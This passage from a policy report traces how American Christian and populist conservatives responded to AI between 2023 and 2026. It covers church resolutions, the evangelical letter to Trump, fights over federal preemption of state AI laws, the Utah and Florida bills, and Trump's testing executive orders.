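Carlson's warnings are more useful for blocking deregulation than for passing safety rules, though no vote in Congress can be traced to him. Trump needs Congress to override state AI laws by statute, and a few nervous Republicans may be enough to stop that. Developers also need local permission to build, so local opposition can block a project without any national program. Supporters of mandatory testing, however, have to assemble a majority in Congress and agree on a text.

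The Washington Examiner's *Could Tucker Carlson run in 2028?* (2026) reported that Carlson's manifesto drew more than 1.5 million views on X and almost 700,000 on YouTube within two days. A Republican senator can dismiss him as a man who has left the party, but doubts from broadcasters who have stayed with Fox are harder to dismiss. One of them, Tomi Lahren, raised concerns about data centers in Fox News Radio's *Final Thoughts* (2026) on December 5, 2026, a month after the midterms. She drew on her upbringing in rural South Dakota and her life in Tennessee, and focused on what Big Tech's expansion could mean for rural communities rather than on loss of control.

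## Christian conservatives' objections to AI

Christian conservatives took written positions on AI years before most conservative broadcasters discussed it. In June 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, called on government leaders to regulate AI carefully. Evangelicals are among Trump's most loyal supporters, so their doubts are harder for the White House to dismiss than Tucker Carlson's. But church leaders mostly state principles rather than propose laws, and some Christians have used the same principles to defend the AI companies.

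### The religious arguments and the policies they support

Most of the arguments start from the first chapter of the Bible, in which God creates human beings in his own image. Christians infer that every person has a worth that does not depend on ability. *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which the Southern Baptist Convention adopted in 2023, states that human value is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". On this view, outperforming people at every task would not give a machine dignity or take any from the workers it replaces. Human rights are a secular parallel, since a newborn baby has them as fully as a physicist does. The argument supports protecting workers and denying AI systems legal personhood, but it does not limit how powerful an AI system may be.

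Some Christians also cite human abilities when defending human worth, an argument that becomes riskier as AI improves. Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation wrote in *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas' Is One We All Need* (2026) that people have reason, freedom and "a capacity for love that no machine can touch". According to Letters from Leo's *'The Grand Humbling'*, Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and later left the administration, pointed out that humanity is building machines smarter than itself in fields of thought that people invented. If human worth depended on reasoning, each new model would threaten it. The Baptists avoid this problem because they hold that God grants human worth regardless of ability.

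In the same chapter, God gives humans dominion over the earth, which Christians usually understand as authority together with responsibility. The Baptist delegates concluded that people alone bear moral responsibility for how they develop and use AI. By that reasoning, a commander who lets software choose targets gives up a duty he had no right to give up. An article in The Washington Stand, published by the Family Research Council, a Christian lobbying group, urged Congress to require human decisions wherever errors are irreversible, such as in military targeting, nuclear command, law enforcement, medical triage and major financial systems. This is one of the most concrete proposals from the Christian right. It also has a secular justification, because voters can remove an official and lawyers can cross-examine one, but they cannot do either to a machine.

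The charge of idolatry, the worship of something people have made, is more directly about superintelligence. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes a January 2025 Vatican warning that AI may be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because it can speak, or seems to. The charge applies even if the machine is not conscious, as long as people trust and obey it as they should obey only God. Christians often also cite the Tower of Babel, whose builders God scattered for their pride in trying to reach heaven. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to ban superintelligence even if engineers could make it safe.

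Faith in God's power can also weaken the case for a ban. The Baptist delegates ended their resolution by declaring that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can "usurp the sovereignty and power of God". Some believers may therefore conclude that AI cannot destroy humanity, though most believers take precautions against other disasters.

Companion chatbots conflict with a different part of Christian teaching, which holds that sexual love belongs in marriage and that spouses have obligations to each other. A chatbot offers affection without another person, so its user never has to forgive anyone or raise a child. An essay in Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine, accused technology companies of selling lonely people "artificial intimacy" with machines that pretend to be persons. Stiven Peter's *Romancing the Machine* (2026), an essay in the conservative religious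 journal First Things, opens with an Anthropic researcher who was asked whether the company's model, Claude, was conscious. The researcher asked whether the question was about a single session or all of them together, and it is similarly unclear which of these a user in love with Claude would love.

This objection is an argument for the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots. Terry Schilling of the socially conservative American Principles Project endorsed the bill as protection against explicit content and "manipulative conversations". The religious objection also applies to adults, but the bill would still let them use companions.

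Many Christians regard transhumanism as a rival religion because transhumanists hope to achieve through engineering much of what Christians expect from God, including eternal life and a transformed world. In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, a podcast page for Religion News Service, Woodward (2026) describes "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, with its own visions of salvation and extinction. Some Christians therefore distrust the companies' aims, and they use this argument to support a ban on superintelligence. The argument is a poor basis for most other rules because a model's safety does not depend on what its makers believe about the afterlife.

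### Southern Baptist statements from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Russell Moore, then head of the Southern Baptists' policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI (Christianity Today, 2019). More than 70 leaders signed the statement of principles on AI that the commission released that year.

The 2023 resolution, adopted at the denomination's annual meeting, went further. The delegates wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope", meaning confidence in how God will bring history to its end, and without "uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They complained that companies often develop technology only for profit and efficiency, gravely harming human dignity. They asked leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. In The Christian Post, a former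 head of the commission recommended the resolution to "every serious human inhabitant of the planet".

Resolutions are not binding on Southern Baptist churches, and this one proposed no law or agency. A Baptist senator could have cited it to support Biden's AI order, issued four months later, or voted to repeal the order without contradicting the resolution. The delegates never withdrew their call for careful regulation, so it remained the denomination's position through the 2024 campaign, but it was so general that Trump had little to object to.

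The Southern Baptists did not make AI a priority either when it became a major political issue. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists the 11 resolutions that delegates adopted in Orlando in June 2026, on subjects from assisted suicide to immigration, and none concerns AI policy. The closest is about churches in "a digital age". The Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) says that baptism and the Lord's Supper must take place in person, and does not mention AI.

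### The evangelical letter to Trump

On May 21, 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent him an open letter about AI. Both had supported him for years. Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore served on the evangelical board of his first campaign. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the first signers, and others later signed through an online form. The signers include Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

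The text, which appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), repeatedly praises Trump. The signers called him "the AI President" and told him that he led the world "by Divine Providence" and that God had placed him in office "for such a time as this". The last phrase comes from the biblical story of Esther, a queen who used her position to save her people from slaughter. Evangelical readers would recognize it as a compliment that also implies a duty.

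The signers assured Trump that they did not want AI to slow down. "There is no alternative. We must win," they wrote of the race with other countries. But they opposed winning "at any cost", and they wanted AI tools that cure diseases, not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Although they had good reason to please the president, they clearly raised the risk of losing control of AI, which several of his AI advisers dismissed, as Perrigo noted.

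The signers did not explain what the United States should do if the fastest way to win was to build such a machine. The only institution they requested was an advisory council, or an existing agency given the same task, to consider what AI "SHOULD do" as well as what it can do. It would include religious people and ethicists, but they did not ask for it to have power over companies.

Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which later organized Bannon's joint appearance with Bernie Sanders, shared the letter with journalists. The institute's help may have influenced the wording about uncontrollable machines. Still, Johnnie Moore and Rodriguez signed the letter at some risk to their standing with Trump, and it shows that religious leaders could stay loyal to him without accepting his advisers' view of AI danger. It is weaker evidence that such leaders would support binding rules against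 his wishes.

### The National Conservatism Conference

The tone was much harsher in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual meeting of nationalist politicians and intellectuals. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke on a panel called "AI and the American Soul". He urged populists to wage a holy war against AI developers, whom he called "apostates to our faith", traitors to the nation and threats to children.

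Hours later, Miller took the microphone at another session and confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. He said the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He described people in the industry as mostly secular, liberal transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and a "communism" based on government payments to everyone. He also accused them of viewing humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

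Some of this criticism was unfair. Musk made the bootloader comparison famous in 2014, but he said he hoped it was wrong. Developers who predict mass unemployment do not necessarily want it, and several have proposed payments because they fear the consequences.

Sankar had defended the industry in a speech just before Miller confronted him, arguing that the founders of technology companies were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. The comparison suited a nationalist audience but did not address the religious objection, since a heroic founder can still build something that should not exist. Few people in the hall seemed to agree with him by the end of the conference.

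Hawley also spoke, less than a month before introducing his bill on testing advanced AI, and described technology leaders' transhumanism as a threat to working people. Some of the other speakers accepted that AI was here to stay and could do some good, while others called further development "civilizational suicide". Bannon received loud applause when he said in his closing remarks that he did not want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people.

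### The Institute for Family Studies

Another speaker, Michael Toscano, directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life. He attacked the argument about China that most Republican leaders rely on. In his view, the government was asking Americans to give up everything, even the happiness of later generations, to win the race. He also wanted conservatives to learn from labor unions, which have long experience of confronting new machines.

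Toscano relies little on theology. He judges a policy by whether it helps people marry, earn a living and raise children, and a secular conservative could accept his argument. He does not establish how much family life would suffer if China led in AI, a question that supporters of the AI race would raise.

In practice, the institute has worked mainly to defend states' right to regulate AI. On November 24, 2025, Toscano signed a letter urging congressional leaders not to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the text. The signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Mat Staver, founder of the Christian legal group Liberty Counsel. About 20 rabbis also signed, so the signers were not only from the religious right.

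"We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," the signers wrote. They mainly argued that people closest to a community usually understand its needs best. Catholics call this principle subsidiarity, and it gives religious conservatives a reason to prefer state laws even when they expect some of those laws to be bad. The signers also wanted federal protections against predatory digital environments for children, pornographic images made without consent, and unaccountable software that manages workers, but they did not mention loss of control over AI.

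The institute supported the campaign with a poll. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that respondents opposed adding the ban to the defense bill by three to one, and that majorities in both parties opposed blocking state rules. The Family Research Council had taken the same side earlier in 2025. Its director for religious liberty, Arielle Del Turco, told The Washington Stand that a proposed moratorium on state laws was "completely unjustifiable" and cited the danger of chatbots to children and families.

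### How American conservatives used Pope Leo's encyclical

On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, or "magnificent humanity". Much of the text concerns AI. Leo had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who was pope during the Industrial Revolution and wrote about the rights of workers.

In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), Devan Patel presented Pope Leo's encyclical as support for the populist right. By his account, Leo rejects transhumanism, wants displaced workers to find meaningful jobs rather than live permanently on assistance, and warns against state surveillance. The pope also says that legislators may hold technology companies accountable for harm to children. Patel connected this point with two bills in Congress, the CHATBOT Act and Senator Marsha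 Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. He cited the duty of care toward minors in Blackburn's draft but did not mention its federal testing of advanced models, which most Republicans oppose.

Patel advises clients on relations between Washington, Silicon Valley and Rome, so his business benefits when the three agree. He acknowledged that the pope and Trump differ on military AI, and that the Vatican's worry about concentrated wealth and power fits badly with deregulation, but he said these disagreements were not fatal. For populists, though, the companies' power is close to the center of the dispute.

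Trump's allies praised the encyclical without committing themselves to much. In *AFPI Responds to Pope's Encyclical*, the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute agreed that what people "should" do must moderate what they "can" do. The evangelical signers had told Trump much the same a year earlier. The institute then credited his administration with leading on development and oversight. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, told NBC News that the parts he had read sounded "very profound", but that the application of moral principles changes with the world, according to the National Catholic Reporter. In May 2025, he had said that the Catholic Church was better equipped than the government to provide moral leadership on AI.

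*Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, a post in Letters from Leo, a newsletter about the pope, reported that, only days after the encyclical came out, Trump went ahead with his shelved AI order and Vance cited the pope's words to an audience of Air Force cadets. The timing alone does not show that the pope changed Trump's mind, and hackers and security officials had given Trump other reasons to act.

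Other conservatives were hostile to the encyclical. *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026) quotes one critic who called it "a deeply anti-American screed in favor of technocratic regulation". The same article describes lectures that Thiel, the investor who helped start Vance's career, gave in Rome earlier that year. Thiel reportedly suggested that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world, would probably be a Luddite who wants to slow or stop progress. If he is right, a treaty to pause AI could be part of the evil that Christians should resist. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, replied with an essay titled "The American Heresy: Should We Burn Peter Thiel?"

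### Christian arguments for AI

Most Christian supporters of AI do not share Thiel's theory. More commonly, they argue that God gave people the ability to make tools and expects them to use it. The Southern Baptists accepted this in 2023, when they wrote that AI "can be harnessed for human flourishing". The evangelicals who wrote to Trump said that their ministries already use the latest technology to reach millions of people, and that Christian scientists and teachers founded the first hospitals and universities in many countries.

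Gloo, a Colorado company that sells software and AI tools to churches, has built a business on this idea. Its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, the former head of the chipmaker Intel. Gloo also tests how well leading AI models' answers support human flourishing, including faith and relationships. Christians who avoid AI entirely leave others to decide how a chatbot answers a teenager's question about God, and Gloo's tests at least let Christians compare the answers. But Gloo earns money when churches adopt AI. A model that gives excellent pastoral advice could also still be dangerous if it escaped control.

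In *Logos-Like Machines*, a Catholic case for AI in the conservative Crisis Magazine, Primeau (2026) expects the technology to start serious conversations about "man's nature and destiny". Some evidence supports this, since the arguments about image and idolatry reached a large secular audience only after chatbots became popular. But the benefit would come from the questions AI raises, and people can ask those without building more powerful models.

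Charles Camosy (2026), a Catholic moral theologian, defended the people who work at AI laboratories in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*. He conceded that transhumanism has "a foothold" in Silicon Valley but maintained that many laboratory employees share the Church's pro-human vision. This usefully corrects Miller, who condemned nearly a whole industry for the views of its most extreme members. It also suggests a different strategy for Christians, which is to look for allies inside the companies. But employees' good intentions are a limited safeguard, since those who share the Church's values still work for firms that compete to release stronger models.

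### Christian responses to the September 2026 warnings

When current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned in September 2026 that AI could endanger humanity, some Christian outlets took the warning more seriously than many Fox News hosts did. CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), from the network that the evangelist Pat Robertson founded, reported that leaders of both parties were promising to examine the dangers more closely.

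In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Christianity Today, September 16, 2026), Russell Moore asked why no one seemed to care that the heads of the leading AI companies considered their systems almost beyond human control. His title suggests that these executives can correctly report a danger in their own laboratories even if they are arrogant, rich and possibly self-interested, a common conservative reason for ignoring their warnings.

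Russell Moore is a longtime critic of Trump and not a populist. In *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way*, published in February, Moore (2025) attacked Musk's power in the government and, like Bannon, mocked technology billionaires as "broligarchs". But he had been very worried about AI since 2019, and readers who left him over Trump are unlikely to return because of AI. His essay shows that concern about AI extends beyond Trump's movement, but it is little evidence of whether that concern is growing within the movement.

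Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer, is closer to the mainstream of the Christian right. In The Christian Post's *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026), published two days after Moore's essay, he warned that AI could speed up decisions in a world already at war until leaders had only minutes to interpret an ambiguous attack. He thought this might be a greater near-term danger than machines turning against mankind. "Speed is not wisdom," he wrote. He described proposals by American and Chinese experts to keep AI away from nuclear command systems, leave humans in charge of major cyberattacks and set up a hotline for AI emergencies. Those measures would restrain armed forces but would not limit which models companies could train.

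## The fight over state AI laws and Trump's executive orders

The religious conservatives who defended state AI laws in November 2025 were joining a months-old dispute on the right over preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on a subject or forbids states to pass them. Republicans generally want companies to be able to sell nationwide under one set of rules. Many also think that states should govern themselves and that a governor shouldn't have to wait for Washington before protecting children. These two goals conflicted on AI because states had written most of the binding rules and Congress had written very few.

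Trump made the case for a single market in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules are hard on companies, especially start-ups, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond their own borders. The argument about regulating across borders is strongest for rules on how companies build a model, since a developer can hardly train a separate one for each state. It is weaker for rules on what a company offers to children, because an app can behave differently in different places.

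In February 2026, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that developing a model to compete with China was "one thing", but that he would get involved once companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement was also about whether a federal law would ever replace the state ones. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida thought it would not. "Big tech won't let Congress do anything," he said in March, as quoted in WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. Someone who believes that will see preemption as simply deregulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed preemption without a replacement but later drafted a single federal rulebook herself.

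### Two defeats in Congress

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed a ten-year version, and the Senate version used federal broadband money to press states to comply. Blackburn had negotiated a softer compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, then abandoned it and moved to delete the whole provision. Cruz voted with her. The margin therefore overstates Republican opposition to preemption, since senators who favored it had little reason to vote for it once it was certain to lose.

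Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republicans were circulating new language against state AI laws. Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defense bill, but Congress refused again. A draft executive order that tied federal grants to state AI policy had already leaked. The White House had put the order on hold, but Axios reported that it was "back in play" after the second defeat.

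### How the December order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, with Cruz standing beside him. A president cannot repeal a state law by signing an order. Courts can strike one down and Congress can override it, while a federal agency can displace it only with authority that Congress has granted. Trump's order therefore relies on lawsuits and money:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for example as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce.
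- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- States on the list would lose part of their remaining money from a federal broadband program, namely funds for purposes other than building networks.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to pass a conflicting AI law, or not to enforce one it already had while the grant lasted.
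- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, would examine whether federal disclosure standards and the ban on deceptive business practices could displace some state laws.

Withholding grants could work faster than the lawsuits. A judge might take years to decide whether a state law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans was constitutional. But the commerce secretary could put the law on the list within months, and the state would then have to choose between the law and the grant. A legislature still debating a bill might drop it to avoid that choice.

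The order also directed Trump's advisers to write a proposal for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. The proposal had to spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, and the order's sections on lawsuits and grants contain no exemption for child safety. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House separately said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

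DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley both objected to the order. Joe Allen of "War Room" told Mitchell that states could "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI and that people should use them "as much as possible to impede these companies' advancement". Most defenders of state laws describe them as protection for residents. Allen was unusually open about wanting to use them to slow the industry down, which is the purpose the White House suspects they serve.

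### Four coalitions around Trump

In January 2026 Mitchell described four coalitions competing for the president's attention on AI. The categories come from policy experts and activists she interviewed for the Daily Signal.

| Coalition | Main aim | People associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tech accelerationists | Rapid AI development with few rules | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Elon Musk |
| Populists | Protecting jobs and rebuilding manufacturing | Steve Bannon, Joe Allen |
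| Pro-family | Putting the well-being of children and families first | Michael Toscano |
| National security | Keeping American chips and AI technology from China | Josh Hawley |

The accelerationists had the most money and the best positions in government. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, who worked under him, had been a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. The firm had backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political action committee that was running advertisements in Texas and New York, two states that had passed AI safeguards. Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive" to the accelerationists, though Krishnan's career is evidence only of a connection to them.

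The other three coalitions had a common opponent but different priorities. Toscano wanted a federal interagency working group on technology and the family, and a council where religious Americans could advise Trump's science adviser. Hawley had introduced a bill to stop trade in AI technology with China. None of these proposals depends on state laws. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, whom Mitchell quoted on national security, wanted to hold technology companies accountable but warned that too much regulation could mean losing to China. Someone with his priorities could accept preemption if it came with a decent federal law.

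Mitchell's account is more reliable on who was lobbying than on who was winning, because most of her named sources opposed the accelerationists. An administration official did tell her that AI was among the most contentious issues facing the White House, but blamed the controversy on "the way people are pushing for it and where those people come from".

### Utah's bill on AI developers

The first visible test came in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have required large AI companies to assess catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish plans for dealing with both, and report safety incidents to a state office. It would also have imposed civil penalties on companies that failed to comply and legally protected employees who reported dangers. Fiefia often spoke of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old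 Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and whose family sued OpenAI.

HB 286 was partly a frontier AI bill, so it is more relevant to the 2024 divide than most Republican chatbot bills. It also avoided several things conservatives dislike. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the bill created no new agency, left technical design alone and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. The bill applied only to large developers, so Trump's concern about start-ups was hardly relevant to it.

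A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously in late January. On February 12 the White House sent the Republican majority leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which it said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". It proposed no amendments and gave no reason except that the bill conflicted with the administration's AI agenda. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when reporters asked. "They want it both ways," Toscano told NPR. He found the concern hard to believe from Sacks, who had pushed harder than anyone to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China.

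Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside days after the memo, and it never received a final vote. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the "mid-session attack memo" for the bill's death. Her group had supported the bill, though, and KUER reported that it had been stalled since early February, before the memo arrived. Better evidence of the memo's influence is that House Speaker Mike Schultz, who had a large say in what reached the floor, said publicly that he understood the administration's worries about states legislating on national security. The memo probably did not cause all of the bill's troubles, but it gave Republican leaders a strong reason not to rescue it.

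Fiefia sponsored a second bill in the same session, on companion chatbots. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, and banned content that encourages them toward suicide or sexual behavior. That bill passed the House and went to the Senate while HB 286 sat on the floor, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. The same Republican majority had both bills before it, but HB 286 covered catastrophic risk as well as child safety.

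The episode angered Republicans elsewhere. In a March 3 letter, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, citing the exemptions in his own order, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They defended laws "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" as well as laws for children, and called state action consistent with conservative principles. The letter is good evidence that some elected Republicans would publicly contradict the White House on frontier AI. Still, the signers were a small share of the several thousand Republican state legislators, and not all of them wanted a confrontation. Thad Claggett of Ohio, who had a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, said he planned to ask the White House for its views once the text was ready.

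### DeSantis and the Florida House

In Florida, Governor DeSantis, who had a national following, urged the legislature to pass an "AI Bill of Rights", warning that unrestrained AI would bring "an age of darkness and deceit". The bill would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent, let parents keep their children away from AI tools at school, and stopped state offices from using Chinese AI. Companies would have had 45 days to correct a violation before facing fines of up to $50,000 (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). The state Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on March 4 (AI Law Wiki, *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*).

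House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, would not bring the bill to a vote. DeSantis then called a special session for late April, mainly to redraw congressional districts, and added AI to the agenda. On April 28 the Senate passed the bill again almost unanimously, but Perez again refused to hold a vote, this time because nobody had filed the bill before the session opened, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (2026).

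Perez said throughout that AI was a matter for the federal government and that he agreed with Trump. Caputo also reported that the administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill. Much of the bill concerned children and parental consent, so that contact is hard to reconcile with the White House's promise to leave child protection to the states.

But Perez had other reasons to refuse. He and DeSantis had long been feuding, and the House opposed most of what the governor wanted. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) reports that in the same special session the House also rejected DeSantis's "medical freedom" bill, which the White House was not known to oppose. So Perez might well have blocked the AI bill anyway, and Trump's position let him do so without appearing to side with technology companies against parents. The evidence for White House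 influence is weaker in Florida than in Utah, where the Speaker had no comparable feud with the sponsor.

### What the administration did in court

States kept legislating. By June 2026 their lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including some from Republicans, the policy director of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Illinois legislators passed a bill with nearly unanimous support that would make developers of the largest models plan against catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check that they follow their plans. Republicans there voted for a stricter frontier AI rule than the one their colleagues in Utah had set aside. They were in the minority, and the bill would have passed without them. That made their votes less risky, but also harder to explain as obedience to their own leaders.

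The same Associated Press report found no sign in mid-June that the White House had sued over a state AI law or withheld any money. In April, however, the Justice Department had moved to intervene in a suit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not tell reporters whether the case was the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

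Colorado's AI law was a useful target for the administration, since populists dislike diversity rules as much as the tech right does. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration still cited the law in a new proposal against state AI laws, even though Colorado had repealed it by July.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make naked images of real people. A federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The filing does not prove that the administration approves of such tools, since a law can have a good purpose and still be unconstitutional. But this case was more awkward than the previous one because the federal government sided with Musk's company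 against a state that had tried to stop fake sexual images, one of the harms that religious and pro-family conservatives mention most often.

### The March 2026 framework

In March 2026, the administration published a proposal asking Congress to override state AI laws that did not fit its policy and to pass laws protecting children, intellectual property and free speech. The request for child-safety legislation was a real concession to populists, because the failed 2025 moratorium had offered states no federal rules in exchange.

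The other concession was on electricity bills. At the State of the Union address on February 24, Trump said that technology companies "have the obligation to provide for their own power needs" for data centers, as Mintz (2026) reported. The White House followed in March with a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The two concessions addressed the complaints that Republican voters were most likely to raise at a town meeting, but they did not address loss of control, require anyone to test a model, or change the deregulatory position on frontier AI.

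Congress did not pass the framework. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and leading members of both parties attacked it within days. By late September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

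The legal question was still open at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the December order. The populist right and its allies had kept Congress from overriding state laws for a year and a half, but they had not stopped the White House from discouraging new ones.

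### The order Trump did not sign

In May 2026 the White House came close to adopting a modest safety measure of its own. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, so good at finding flaws in software that the company restricted who could use it. Officials feared that hackers with a similar model could attack banks or power grids. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that they spent weeks drafting an order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support.

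The Commerce Department wanted to stay in charge of the testing, the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over, and the draft gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws. Officials also disagreed about how far the government should go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that it might license models much as it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

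Hassett's suggestion was close to what Bannon and the other signers of the Humans First letter requested that month. They compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear technology and aircraft. Toscano also signed, according to The Decoder. A voluntary order would have created a testing system but no power to block a release.

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

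Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order. Only anonymous sources have described what the three men said and how much it mattered. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks told Trump voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Critics had made the same objection to Hawley's testing bill. Earlier in the week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the order.

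Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* gave a slightly different version, citing people familiar with the matter. They said the lobbying worked because Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. Sympathy at the council is a little surprising because its director had just proposed licensing, but his staff may have disagreed with him. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". That source was hardly neutral, having dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted".

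Given the timing, the calls probably prompted the cancellation. They may not have changed Trump's mind, because he had opposed AI rules since 2023. There is no comparable evidence that the populists influenced him. None of these accounts describes Trump discussing their public letter with anyone.

Semafor's anonymous sources also said that the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek AI regulation in the states. If that is true, officials let a large company pursue state regulation three months after calling a bill by Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, unfixable. However, OpenAI may have wanted milder laws than Fiefia did.

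### The order he signed in June

On June 2, twelve days after the canceled signing ceremony, Trump signed a version of the order without holding one. Companies may give the government access to the models it covers for up to 30 days, but nothing in the order may be read as requiring a license or permit. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the order as narrower than the May draft, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two "nearly identical".

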